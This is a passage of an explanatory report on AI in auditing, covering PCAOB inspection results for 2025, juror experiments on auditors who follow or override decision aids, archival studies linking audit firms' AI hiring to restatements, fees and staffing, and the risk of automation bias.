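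That plan could save inspectors time. But if a firm uses a scoring tool to assess risk and the tool wrongly rates a client as low risk, the auditor could do less testing and the inspector could choose a different audit. Selecting some audits at random would help guard against this.

The PCAOB has also asked the public how it should change its inspections and inspection reports, and how it could use AI itself, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting*. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* reports that, in reply, the Federal Housing Finance Agency wanted a focus on fraud risks and complex valuations, and the ratings agency S&P Global asked for more information about how auditors perform in areas of significant judgment.

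### The results published in August 2026

On 13 August 2026 the PCAOB published its reports on the 2025 inspections of the six largest US firms. Ho and Flook give the share of inspected audits with Part I.A deficiencies in each year's inspections:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
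| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributed its result directly to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. According to a CFO Dive article quoted by Jenkins (2026) in *AI*, the investment included wider use of AI and analytics, but EY also standardised and simplified its audit process, removed unnecessary steps, and spent more on training and pay. The result does not reflect the generative and agentic tools that EY introduced in 2026.

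Kramer doubts that better auditing explains the whole fall. Chance alone would produce a drop as large as EY's about once in 6,000 times, and one as large as the Big Four's about once in 14,000, according to calculations he had the AI model Claude do and checked himself. If the Big Four's rate had followed its trend since 2022, it would have been about 17 percent, or about 14 percent if the trend is measured from 2023.

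The CLS Blue Sky Blog article gives Kramer's reasons for suspecting the regulator. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The law firm King & Spalding told firms that there had never been a better time to challenge inspection findings. The Big Four reports had all carried the same date the previous year, but this time the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last. The PCAOB also published no staff study explaining the improvement, although it had published one the year before.

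Kramer thinks the PCAOB may have removed findings after firms challenged their draft reports. He thinks the SEC is less likely to have intervened, because the PCAOB would normally have published a redacted report during an SEC review, and none appeared. He acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

The timing counts against his explanation. Botic said in December 2025 that preliminary results already showed fewer Part I.A findings at the six firms, and the new board members did not take office until February 2026, so at least some of the drop seems to have happened before they arrived. But Botic gave no figures, so later changes to the draft reports could still have made the drop larger.

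### Why the fall can't be assigned to AI

Kramer's calculations make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't show whether audits improved, the PCAOB selected easier ones, or inspectors became more lenient. He treats each year's audits as comparable samples, although the PCAOB selects most of them for their risk. He also singled out EY after seeing that its rate had fallen the most, which makes the odds look more extreme than they are.

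If inspectors changed which audits they select, the deficiency rate could fall even if no audit improved. Suppose they find deficiencies in 30 percent of high-risk audits and 5 percent of the others. If 60 percent of the selected audits are high-risk, the overall rate is 20 percent. For selection alone to reduce it to 8 percent, the high-risk share would have to fall to 12 percent. A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall. The FRC found no significant difference in quality between the higher- and lower-risk audits it inspected, which also suggests that selection is not the main explanation, if US audits are similar.

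There is reason to be cautious about a single year's results from either regulator. The CAQ, which welcomed the improvement, accepts that results may not be representative of a firm's audits or directly comparable from year to year. The FRC warned in 2025 that, with samples of this size, one year's change can't give a complete picture of a firm's performance.

Even if the audits did improve, the published rates don't show whether AI or EY's other changes were responsible. The PCAOB reports rates for whole firms and doesn't compare audits that used a particular tool with similar ones that didn't. Rates fell at all six firms, and BDO's fell by 26 percentage points, more than EY's 23. Jenkins can only guess about the other Big Four firms, but finds it hard to imagine that technology played no part there.

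The UK's experience is also a reason not to assume that more technology brings better results. By 2020 the largest UK firms routinely used analytics, yet the FRC judged overall audit quality unsatisfactory. It had rated only 75 percent of the FTSE 350 audits it inspected in 2018/19 as good or needing limited improvements. Most of the problems with revenue arose where the accounting was complex and analytics were not the main test. Wider use of analytics had helped audit teams understand revenue better, but inspectors had not seen it lead to significant corrections. In 2025/26 the results of the UK's Big Four were largely unchanged, with at least 89 percent of the inspected audits at each firm in the top two grades.

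The PCAOB could learn more by recording which tools each inspected team used and comparing similar audits with and without them, provided inspectors applied the same standard to both groups. But the Part I.A deficiency rate measures how often teams failed to obtain enough evidence, not how many misstatements they found. If an AI assistant helped teams record their evidence more completely, the rate could fall even if they found no more misstatements.

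## How jurors and litigators judge an auditor who used AI

Inspectors can fault an audit even if the accounts were right and nobody lost money, but a negligence lawsuit comes from someone who lost money, usually after a misstatement has come to light. In the United States a jury may decide whether the auditor has to pay, so laypeople who already know that the audit failed may judge how the auditor used an AI tool.

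### What a lender or investor has to prove

To win a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the auditor owed them a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable auditor would have. The breach must also have caused the claimant a loss.

Suppose the $480,000 posting to consulting revenue at 11:40 p.m. on 31 December was fictitious, and similar entries made the accounts materially wrong. A bank relied on the audited accounts, lent the company $10 million and lost $4 million. The bank must first show that the auditor owed a duty to lenders as well as to the client, and courts in different places set different limits on that duty. It must then show that a careful auditor would have caught the entries, and that the bank would not have made the loan had it known about them.

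An AI tool matters mainly to the question of breach. An auditor might breach the duty of care by following a wrong output without checking it, by overriding a correct one without good reason, or by not using a tool that a careful auditor would have used. The tool's mistake is not in itself a breach, because even a well-tested tool can mislead a careful auditor. A careless auditor can also escape liability if the carelessness did not cause the loss. If the company had forged the consulting contract and the customer was part of the scheme, an auditor who followed up the entry might still not have found the fraud.

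### Overriding a reliable tool

The clearest evidence on how jurors judge auditors who follow or override a tool comes from *The effects of decision-aid use and reliability on jurors' evaluations*, by Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002). The tool was a decision aid that gave the auditor a recommendation, and it predates generative AI. Participants acting as jurors judged an audit failure in which the auditor had followed the aid, overridden it or not used one. The aid was either highly reliable or not.

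When the aid was highly reliable, jurors assigned more responsibility to an auditor who overrode it than to one who had no aid. They assigned less to an auditor who followed it, even though its recommendation turned out to be wrong. When the aid had low reliability, using it made almost no difference. A reliable tool therefore seems to protect auditors who make commission errors but increase the blame on those who use their own judgment and get it wrong.

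Rufus found a similar result in *Effects of Decision-Aid Use on Evaluations of Tax Preparer Liability*, which used 226 qualified jurors and a case about a lawsuit against a tax practitioner. Following the aid's recommendation reduced liability, but in this study it did so whether or not the aid was reliable.

One possible reason is that people come to see a firm's own tool as the standard of care. Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993), in *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes on Perceptions*, noted that some firms adopted decision aids to hold staff to a standard the firms could defend in court, and warned that it may work against auditors who depart from it. *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures* applies the same reasoning to an experiment with American judges and predicts that they will treat an aid built by practitioners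 as a sign of what auditors normally do.

### Testing everything or testing a sample

Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Sanderson studied full-population testing in *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion and Use of Audit Data* (2020, published 2022). They recruited 800 jury-eligible people online. Each read the transcript of an invented trial in which a pension fund sued the auditor of a shipping company for missing a material misstatement of revenue. The auditor had tested either a statistical sample of the company's shipments or all of them with data analytics software.

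The researchers also varied the auditor's separate opinion on the company's internal controls. A clean opinion meant that the auditor had found no serious weakness, and an adverse one warned investors of a weakness in the controls over revenue. The shares of jurors who found the auditor negligent were:

| Opinion on controls | Sample | Full population |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.6% | 34.3% |
| Adverse | 29.4% | 34.2% |

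After a clean opinion, jurors judged the auditor who had used a sample more harshly than the one who had used analytics, and they rated the analytics as better audit work. After an adverse opinion, they blamed the auditor less and the investor more, presumably because the investor had been warned.

The evidence for the advantage of analytics is fairly weak. On a finer scale of negligence, the gap after a clean opinion was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.03). The opposite gap after an adverse opinion was fairly close to significant (p = 0.07), but the researchers treated it as no difference. In a two-sided test of the verdicts alone, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 41.6 and 34.3 percent about 14 percent of the time. Across both opinions, the negligence rate was 35.5 percent with a sample and 34.3 percent with analytics. *Do Audit Data Analytics Influence Juror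 Perceptions of Audit Quality* (2023), a summary for practitioners, says more generally that jurors see auditors who test the full population as less negligent, but these totals barely support that claim.

These jurors thought the audit gave about the same level of assurance whether or not the auditor tested every transaction, even though auditors sometimes worry that full testing will sound like a guarantee.

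*Stakeholder perceptions of data and analytics based auditing techniques* (Ballou, Grenier and Reffett, 2021) is the other main study of analytics. According to Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Sanderson, who describe a 2018 draft, jurors viewed full-population testing and sampling equally favourably, but viewed predictive modelling less favourably than full-population testing. This may be because a rule applied to every shipment is easier to explain to a jury than a prediction from past data.

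### AI in place of a person

Jurors have judged auditors more harshly when AI did work that a person could have done. In *Audit Data Analytics and Jurors' Assessment of Auditor Negligence* (Olvera, Kipp and colleagues, 2020), analytics had produced a large number of exceptions, and either an AI system or members of the audit team chose which ones to follow up. Jurors judged the auditor more negligent when the AI chose. They thought the auditor had done more to cause the failure and could more easily have foreseen it.

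Perceived negligence was highest when the AI made the choice and no auditing standard covered analytics. The PCAOB's 2024 amendments on technology-assisted analysis may help American auditors defend themselves on the second point, although they don't specify which exceptions a team should follow up.

The 2022 conference paper *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity* also found that jurors were more likely to reach a negligence verdict when AI rather than human auditors had performed a procedure. The effect was stronger for complex tasks, and the researchers attributed it to jurors' lower trust in the approach.

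AI can also help the defence if jurors have reason to doubt the auditors' independence. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts on audit firm liability?*, Libby and Witz (2024) ran two experiments that varied whether a human or AI performed the audit procedures, and whether the firm had been careful to appear independent of its client. The appearance of a conflict did less damage to the firm's case when AI had performed the procedures. Their summary for practitioners, *Artificial Intelligence in Auditing*, suggests that firms can use AI to reinforce trust in their objectivity. This benefit is narrower than general protection from liability, since a firm with no apparent conflict has much less to gain from it.

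Jurors may also respond to technology that the auditor did not choose. *Shifting Human/Technology Agency and Auditor Legal Liability* (Kipp, Mauldin and Snow, 2020) reports that judgments of liability could depend on the client's system for processing transactions rather than on how much evidence the auditor had collected. Jurors' general optimism about technology also affected their judgments.

### One fictitious entry and three lawsuits

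The bank's claim over the $480,000 posting could arise in three ways. In the first, the tool flags the entry, the controller calls it a year-end adjustment, and the auditor closes the flag. In the second, the tool gives the entry a low score and the auditor never opens it. In the third, the auditor has no tool and tests a sample that doesn't include it. The experiments suggest different amounts of blame:

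| Study | Flagged, then dismissed | Missed by the tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe and colleagues, reliable aid | Most | Least | In between |
| Lowe and colleagues, unreliable aid | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Sanderson, clean opinion on controls | Not tested | Less | More |
| *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity* | Not tested | More | Less |

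The predictions conflict over whether an auditor whose tool missed the entry is better or worse off than one who had no tool, but they rest on different comparisons. The analytics software covered far more transactions than a sample would have, so jurors could see it as extra care. In the 2022 study, AI took over a procedure from a person, which could look like less care. An auditor who used the tool to extend the team's own testing would therefore probably be easier to defend than one who used it to replace that testing.

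There is less disagreement about the dismissed flag, partly because only the 2002 study tested an override. Olvera and colleagues' findings suggest that the auditor's position could be even worse if the tool flagged the entry and an AI system then left it out of the follow-up sample, because no person would have considered it.

Jurors may judge the dismissed flag differently depending on which error rate they hear. With the tool from the million-entry example, the bank's lawyer can accurately say that the software finds four out of five misstatements, and the auditor's lawyer can accurately say that its flags are wrong 125 times for each time they are right. If reliability matters as much as the 2002 experiment suggests, the verdict could depend on which description the jury accepts.

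### Every dismissed flag is on file

An auditor who tests 60 invoices by hand leaves a record of only those 60, so nothing in the file suggests that the auditor ever looked at the fictitious entry. Full-population testing can leave a row for each of the 10,079 flags, with a score, a reason, who closed it and when. After the fraud comes to light, the bank's lawyer needs only the row for the fictitious entry to show that it was flagged and that someone closed the flag.

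When the auditor reviewed the flag, it had a 0.8 percent chance of being a misstatement and looked like thousands of others, but the jury sees it alone and knows the outcome. Lowe and Reckers (2006), in *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors' evaluations*, describe the effect of knowing the outcome as robust in audit cases. *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases* suggests that hindsight is one cause, because people who know about a bad result overestimate how likely it was beforehand.

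The size of the loss can also affect the standard of care jurors apply. The law holds auditors responsible only if their work fell below that standard, but *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations* (Kadous, 2000) found in an experiment that the consequences of an audit failure could influence how much care jurors demanded. Jurors might therefore consider the same ten-minute check adequate when a bank loses $4 million and careless when a company's collapse wipes out thousands of pensions.

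Lawyers can also choose how to present the record. *Effects of data visualizations on jurors' judgments* reports that charts provoking a stronger emotional response led jurors to see more negligence, but only when the data came from a reliable source. The stronger response did not change the damages jurors awarded. An audit firm would find it hard to call its own tool's log unreliable, so a timeline showing the dismissed flag in red could lead jurors to see more negligence.

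The same log can help the auditor if it records the work done on a flag, such as a call to the customer and a signed contract. That entry is evidence of care even if the contract later proves to be forged. An entry with only "year-end adjustment, reviewed" is damaging, especially if the reviewer closed 200 flags in four minutes. A good file may also help indirectly, by making a clean inspection more likely. Grenier, Robertson and colleagues (2025) found that jurors assessed less negligence when the defence could show that PCAOB inspectors had reviewed the audit and found nothing wrong.

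### Deferring to a tool for legal cover

Fear of such a record could lead auditors to accept whatever a tool recommends. *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance* (Gomaa, Hunton and Rose, 2008) tested this with 118 audit practitioners. The practitioners relied more on a decision aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high, and also when the client's controls were more likely to fail.

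*Auditors decision aids*, a seminar abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, adds that the aid's recommendation was unrealistic. Auditors still seemed to defer to it when both risks were high. Those who relied on it heavily had little confidence in their final decisions, but believed that following the aid would help their defense in court. The 2002 study of jurors suggests that these auditors may have been right, if the aid had a good record.

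An auditor who doubts a tool's reassuring score may be legally safer accepting it than writing down a contrary judgment that could turn out to be wrong. But the experiments on jurors don't show that the auditor would still be protected if evidence emerged that they had doubts and kept quiet about them.

There is less evidence that fear of litigation makes auditors avoid tools altogether. According to the seminar abstract, auditors make fairly little use of decision aids in practice, mainly because they are unsure how accurate the aids are and lack refresher training. A team could also keep the tool and shorten the record by raising the cut-off for flagging items, but it would then lose flags for real misstatements along with those that might later embarrass the auditor. If the file shows that the team changed the setting after seeing how many flags it had, the change could become evidence.

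Auditors may be better protected if they write down their own reasoning before the tool gives its answer. The closest support comes from medicine. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes research in which people's views of a radiologist's liability for an error made with AI depended partly on how often the radiologist had looked at the case. Whether jurors would give an auditor similar credit is unknown.

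### From a short transcript to a courtroom

The 800 people in the full-population experiment spent an average of 27 minutes on the task, and 28 percent of them could not correctly recall both the testing method and the opinion on controls. The results were similar without that 28 percent. In a real trial, jurors may hear weeks of testimony, some of it from opposing experts who disagree about what a careful auditor would have done.

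Those experts may bring their own views of technology. *Perceptions about analytics-aided audit quality* (Journal of Accountancy, 2020) describes two experiments in which experienced audit partners and managers rated analytics-based work lower than traditional work that gave the same assurance, apparently because the analytics-based work seemed to take less effort.

The online jurors also gave their verdicts alone, and deliberation could erase or magnify a small difference between groups. Suppose a jury of 12 followed its initial majority, and each juror decided independently at the rates found after a clean opinion. At least seven of the 12 would initially side against the auditor about 19 percent of the time if the auditor had used a sample, and about 8 percent if the auditor had tested everything. Real juries argue, and many courts require more than a bare majority, so these figures only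 illustrate how much group decisions can differ from individual ones.

Many claims against auditors settle before trial. Each side's lawyers still consider jurors' likely views when deciding what to offer or accept, but without a verdict, other auditors don't learn whether using the tool was a good defence. In England, a judge decides an ordinary negligence claim against an auditor without a jury, so the juror experiments are a weaker guide there.

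### What lawyers expect

In *AI – the future of audit*, DAC Beachcroft lawyers Jones and Highley (2026) expect traditional negligence principles to apply to AI-assisted audits in the UK. They think an AI system's error is unlikely to be a defence by itself or to lower the expected standard of care, and that auditors will have to show they made reasonable checks on the technology before and during its use. The obvious risks they list include relying too heavily on automated conclusions and failing to investigate anomalies that AI has identified.

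Their view is harsher on auditors than that of the jurors in the 2002 study, who partly excused an auditor for following a reliable aid that was wrong. The two views can be compatible if the auditor has evidence that the tool is reliable. In the bank's lawsuit, test results showing how often the tool catches fictitious sales would be much more useful than the firm's statement that it had approved the tool.

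An audit firm might also try to recover its loss from the company that sold it the tool. Jones and Highley think vendors are unlikely to be held liable, partly because their standard terms will exclude it, but they add that the question "has yet to be tested". RPC reports that ICAEW wants more clarity on where a developer's responsibilities end and the audit firm's begin. A firm can settle some of this by negotiating its contract before buying a tool.

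Neither law firm cites a case in which an auditor's use of AI decided the outcome. The firms may have missed such a ruling, and settlements are often confidential. For now, the firms' predictions are based on general negligence law and regulators' guidance.

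## Whether audit firms that invest in AI produce better or cheaper audits

To find out whether AI generally makes audits better or cheaper, researchers use existing records to compare thousands of audits, rather than the single failed audit at issue in a lawsuit. These archival studies cover real audits, while the experiments used invented cases. But researchers can't see which tools a team used, how good its work was or what the audit cost the firm, so they have to infer all three.

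### Measuring what outsiders can't see

Researchers can estimate how much a firm invests in AI by counting employees whose résumés mention skills such as machine learning. They can also count job advertisements that mention these skills, but the firm may never have filled those jobs. Neither count shows whether audit teams used AI tools.

Researchers usually identify poor audits by restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. If accounts need correcting, the auditor who approved them probably missed something. A misstatement that nobody discovers does not appear in the data. To measure cost, researchers use the audit fees that listed companies disclose. These fees are what clients paid, so an audit firm that cuts its own costs and keeps the savings will look no more efficient.

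### Fewer restatements at firms that hired AI specialists

Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, analysed more than 310,000 employee profiles from 36 large US audit firms, covering 2010 to 2019. They counted employees as AI workers if their job titles or descriptions contained AI terms, or if they had produced AI-related patents, publications or award-winning work in that job. AI workers' share of staff rose from 0.08 percent in 2010 to 0.37 percent in 2019.

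The researchers examined whether growth in an audit firm's share of AI workers over three years was related to whether its clients later restated their accounts. Their sample contained 20,010 sets of annual company accounts. They adjusted for the year, the client's industry, size, growth and debt, whether the auditor was one of the Big Four, and other factors.

The paper reports its results for a rise of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, which here is 0.07 percentage points of a firm's workforce. It calls the associated change in restatements a "5.0% reduction", meaning five percentage points. Because 14 percent of company-years had a restatement, the estimate is a fall from 140 to 90 per thousand. A 5 percent cut in the rate would lower it only to 133.

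| Kind of restatement | Average per 1,000 company-years | Estimated change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 140 | −50 | 90 |
| Material | 30 | −14 | 16 |
| Related to revenue or accruals | 40 | −19 | 21 |
| Involving the SEC | 10 | −3 | 7 |

These are large effects for so few people. At a firm with 50,000 staff and 800 listed clients, the estimate would link 35 additional AI workers to about 40 fewer restated company-years each year. Those 35 specialists are unlikely to achieve this alone. Their number more plausibly reflects wider spending on software, data and training, or other improvements at the firm.

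Some of the study's checks support the AI explanation. The estimated reduction in restatements barely changed when the researchers accounted for growth in software engineering and general data analysis skills. It was larger in 2014–2017 than in 2010–2013 (49 fewer restatements per thousand, compared with 29), as expected if the tools were improving and spreading. It was also larger for the oldest third of clients than for the youngest (65 compared with 43), perhaps because older companies have more data for a model to learn from. But the researchers found no significant link between AI investment and several other signs of quality, including unusual accruals and errors in auditors' warnings that a company might fail.

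They also interviewed 17 partners at the eight largest US firms between November 2021 and January 2022. All but one reported extensive use of AI, for tasks such as finding anomalies, matching invoices to orders and reading leases. Firms offered up to 30 or 40 AI tools, mostly built centrally, and expected partners to use them on at least two or three clients. All the partners who used AI said it improved quality, but they could not easily have known how many misstatements their teams had missed.

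### Lower fees and slower hiring

Audit fees were 0.9 percent lower one year after the same rise in AI investment and 2.1 percent lower after three years, or about $24,000 and $55,000 less on the average fee of $2.63 million. The one-year estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. Lower fees can reflect more efficient audits, less audit work or tougher competition. Partners told Fedyk and colleagues that clients expect to pay less when auditors use advanced technology, so some of the fall may be due to bargaining.

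The paper also concludes that AI "ultimately displaces human auditors". A rise of one standard deviation in AI investment preceded a 3.6 percent reduction in accounting staff after three years and 7.1 percent after four. The number of junior staff fell by 5.7 and 11.8 percent over the same periods, while the number of managers and partners did not change significantly.

These figures describe growth rates, so a firm can match the estimate and still add accountants. If a firm with 10,000 accountants would otherwise have grown by 20 percent in four years, the estimate implies that it grew by 12.9 percent, or 1,290 people. Accounting staff fell from 35.5 to 32.0 percent of the workforce in the data, but their number rose from about 54,000 to 99,000. Part of that rise may come from better coverage of résumés in later years. The evidence fits slower hiring much better than mass redundancies.

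Job cuts may since have reached senior staff. The Bloomberg Government commentary *AI Is Taking Over Audit Functions. Accounting Needs to Get Ready* (April 2026) links KPMG's plan to cut about 10 percent of its US audit partners to the way AI is changing professional services. It does not compare KPMG with a similar firm that did not adopt the same tools.

### Offices that hired their first AI employee

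Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, studied individual offices instead of whole firms. They used 407,000 résumés covering 648 US offices of 163 audit firms from 2011 to 2019, and treated an office as using AI once it hired its first AI employee. They compared the change at that office with the change over the same period at offices without AI employees. This difference-in-differences design controls for lasting differences between offices, such as a better local reputation.

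Offices that hired an AI employee had 4.3 percent more auditors than expected from the comparison. The increase was 4.7 percent for juniors and 3.3 percent for mid-level staff, with no significant change for senior auditors. In a sample of 34,839 job advertisements, those for the same auditor job became slightly more likely after offices began using AI to list problem-solving, time management and customer service, but not machine learning.

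The results on quality were mixed. Restatements overall did not change significantly. Severe ones, in which a company warns investors not to rely on its earlier accounts, fell by 12 per thousand from an average of 34. Minor ones rose by 19 per thousand, though the rise was not quite significant. Auditors may have prevented the worst errors, or companies may have described similar errors as less serious.

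AI use was also associated with more accurate going-concern opinions, in which auditors warn of substantial doubt about a company's survival. Errors fell from about 18 to 12 per thousand, entirely because fewer companies received a warning and then avoided bankruptcy for a year. The study found no change in the rate of bankruptcies without a warning, but there were only about 54 of these in 18,097 company-years, so it could easily have missed a modest change. A warning to a company that survives is not necessarily a mistake, since a company with a 40 percent chance of failing deserves one.

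Law and Shen found no significant change in fees. They interviewed 11 audit partners, most from the Big Four, who said AI had improved quality but had not reduced fees, partly because the tools were expensive. None thought AI had replaced auditors or would do so.

| | Fedyk and colleagues | Law and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of AI investment | Growth in the firm's share of AI workers | An office's first AI employee |
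| All restatements | 50 fewer per 1,000 | No significant change |
| Severe restatements | 14 fewer per 1,000 | 12 fewer per 1,000 |
| Going-concern errors | No significant change | 6 fewer per 1,000 |
| Audit fees | 0.9% lower after one year, 2.1% after three | No significant change |
| Staff | 7.1% fewer accountants after four years than expected | 4.3% more auditors than expected |

The studies agree most closely on severe restatements. Their staffing findings could both be right, because offices with AI employees can grow relative to other offices while the firm as a whole shrinks. For example, if a firm has 1,000 auditors in each group of offices, and the AI group grows to 1,010 while the other shrinks to 968, the AI offices have 4.3 percent more auditors than the others, but the firm has lost 22. Law and Shen repeated the earlier staffing analysis and questioned whether it was robust,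 because the result depended on controlling for both firm size and Big Four status, which are closely related.

Researchers disagree about whether an office's own AI employees matter. In the first study, AI hiring at an office had little connection with restatements once the researchers accounted for firm-wide AI hiring, and over half of AI workers were in just four states and Washington, D.C. Auditors in an office with no AI specialist can still use a tool that colleagues in another office built. Law and Shen reply that local offices decide how to use the tools and need local staff to adapt them. If both views are partly right, many offices in Law and Shen's comparison group were also using AI, which makes its effect harder to measure.

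### Other explanations for the results

A well-run firm may both hire AI specialists and train its auditors better, so any improvement in its audits may come from the training rather than the AI. Law and Shen found that Big Four offices, and offices that earned more in fees, hired AI employees earlier. Comparing each office with its own past helps account for constant differences between offices, but not for changes such as a new manager who improves hiring, training and technology together. Law and Shen warn against treating their results as causal.

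They tried to address this with an instrumental variable, which should affect the number of auditors only through AI hiring. Their instrument was the percentage of a state's labour force with information technology degrees. The estimate implies that using AI more than doubles the number of auditors in an office, which is not believable. The main analysis found an increase of 4.3 percent. States whose technology workforce is growing probably also have more businesses that need audits, so the instrument may capture general economic growth.

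In the first study, the Big Four audited 16,001 of the 20,010 company-years, but each firm has only one AI figure per year, so eight years give only 32 values for four fifths of the data. If one firm introduced a new audit method in the year its AI staff grew, the change would affect hundreds of clients at once. The statistical tests allowed for similarities in one client's results over time, but not among all the clients of one firm, so the results are probably less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

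Firms can also improve their results by changing which clients they audit. Bloomberg Government's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains* reports that EY dropped some audit clients in its efforts to improve its work. Suppose a firm has 1,000 clients, with 40 restatements among the 100 risky ones and 100 among the other 900. The overall rate is 140 per thousand. Dropping the risky clients reduces it to 111 per thousand, even if auditors catch no more errors than before. Controls for size, debt and growth would remove some of this effect, but they can't capture everything a partner knows about a difficult client.

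Restatements are also too rare to judge most firms individually. A firm with 300 listed clients and a 3 percent rate would average nine material restatements a year, but chance alone could produce three or 15. The delay before errors surface can also distort comparisons of audits before and after a firm adopts AI. Suppose a firm adopts a tool in 2016 and the tool reveals mistakes in the 2014 and 2015 accounts. Both studies count a restatement against the year with the error, so these discoveries would make the earlier years look worse and the improvement after adoption look larger than it was.

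The sizes of some estimates are also unreliable. Law and Shen estimate that restatements involving an SEC investigation fell by 10 per thousand, but the average was only eight per thousand. A simple linear model can produce an impossible result like this when the event is rare.

### When the audited company adopts AI

Some studies with similar titles are about how auditors respond when their clients use AI. A client might process invoices with AI or sell a product that contains it, and either could change the audit even if the auditor used no AI.

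*Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, by Park, Wu and colleagues, used the text of US companies' annual reports to measure AI adoption, separating AI in internal processes from AI in products and services. It found that process AI led to lower audit fees and more disciplined reporting, while product AI made reporting more complex and led auditors to monitor clients more closely. Companies with product AI were more likely to restate their accounts later, but not to have material misstatements. The researchers interpret this as better detection of errors. If they are right, a rise in restatements can be a good sign, which is another reason to be cautious about treating a fall in an audit firm's restatements as an improvement.

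Fedyk and colleagues also tested clients' AI and found almost no connection with restatements. They counted clients' AI workers without separating process AI from product AI, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Accounting and Management Earnings Forecast*, Li, Ma and colleagues used job advertisements for accountants with AI skills to identify companies that had adopted AI, and found that managers' earnings forecasts became more accurate after adoption. More accurate forecasts may make a company's estimates easier to audit, but they don't show whether its auditor uses AI well.

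### Generative assistants came after the data

Both studies of audit firms use data that end in 2019, so they don't cover more recent changes such as Deloitte's connection of generative AI to its audit platform, which it announced in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Deloitte Taps Latest Generative AI to Upgrade Auditor Tools* (2025). There seems to be no published archival study yet of how audit firms' own generative assistants affect restatements or fees. If auditors first used an assistant on 2025 accounts, which companies published in early 2026, a study that allowed three years for restatements would have to wait until 2029.

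Researchers will also need a better measure of AI investment. A firm can license an AI assistant for every auditor without hiring any machine-learning engineers, so its employees' résumés might show no change. Later, thousands of ordinary users may add "generative AI" to their résumés, and a keyword search would count them as specialists.

Job advertisements have the same problem. The Financial Times' *Big Four post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors* analysed more than 50,000 public listings in six countries and found that audit jobs made up just under 3 percent of them in 2025. The Big Four also sell consulting and tax services, so many of the AI specialists they advertise for may never work on an audit.

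Surveys are quicker but measure opinion. In a survey described in Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026), half of the finance leaders said that AI had improved their 2024 audit. A finance chief can tell whether the auditors asked sharper questions, but usually can't tell whether they missed a fraud.

### Better average quality can hide automation bias

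Even if AI caused the fall in restatements, auditors could still trust it too much on some tasks. Suppose a firm's clients have 100 material misstatements, of which 80 are clerical errors and 20 are fictitious sales with tidy paperwork. A new tool is good at finding the clerical errors but gives the fictitious sales low risk scores, and auditors who trust those scores stop looking at contracts they used to check.

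| | Caught without the tool | Caught with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 80 clerical errors | 48 | 72 |
| 20 fictitious sales | 12 | 6 |
| Total caught | 60 | 78 |
| Total missed | 40 | 22 |

The number of missed misstatements falls by almost half, and restatements would probably fall too. But auditors now miss 14 fictitious sales instead of eight. If they had used the tool for clerical errors and kept checking contracts as before, they would have caught 84 misstatements. They miss six of those because they over-rely on the tool, but a study of restatements would show only the overall improvement. If each fictitious sale does far more damage than a clerical error, investors could be worse off even though auditors miss fewer misstatements overall.

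The opposite mistake, ignoring a tool's correct warnings, is just as hard to see. Auditors might ignore half of them and still do better than they did without the tool. The firm's restatement rate would fall, and nobody would know how much further it could have fallen if they had heeded the rest.

Restatements, fees and résumés can't reveal automation bias because they don't show what a tool produced or what the auditor did with it. Law and Shen could not even determine which AI technology a team had used.

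Audit firms could supply some of the missing evidence from their own files. For each restated account, they could check whether a tool flagged the item, whether anyone opened the flag, and what reason they gave for closing it. They would need to do the same for a sample of accounts that were never restated, because auditors also close thousands of harmless flags. The largest UK firms were not formally measuring such effects in 2024, so they would probably have to start by linking records they now keep separately.
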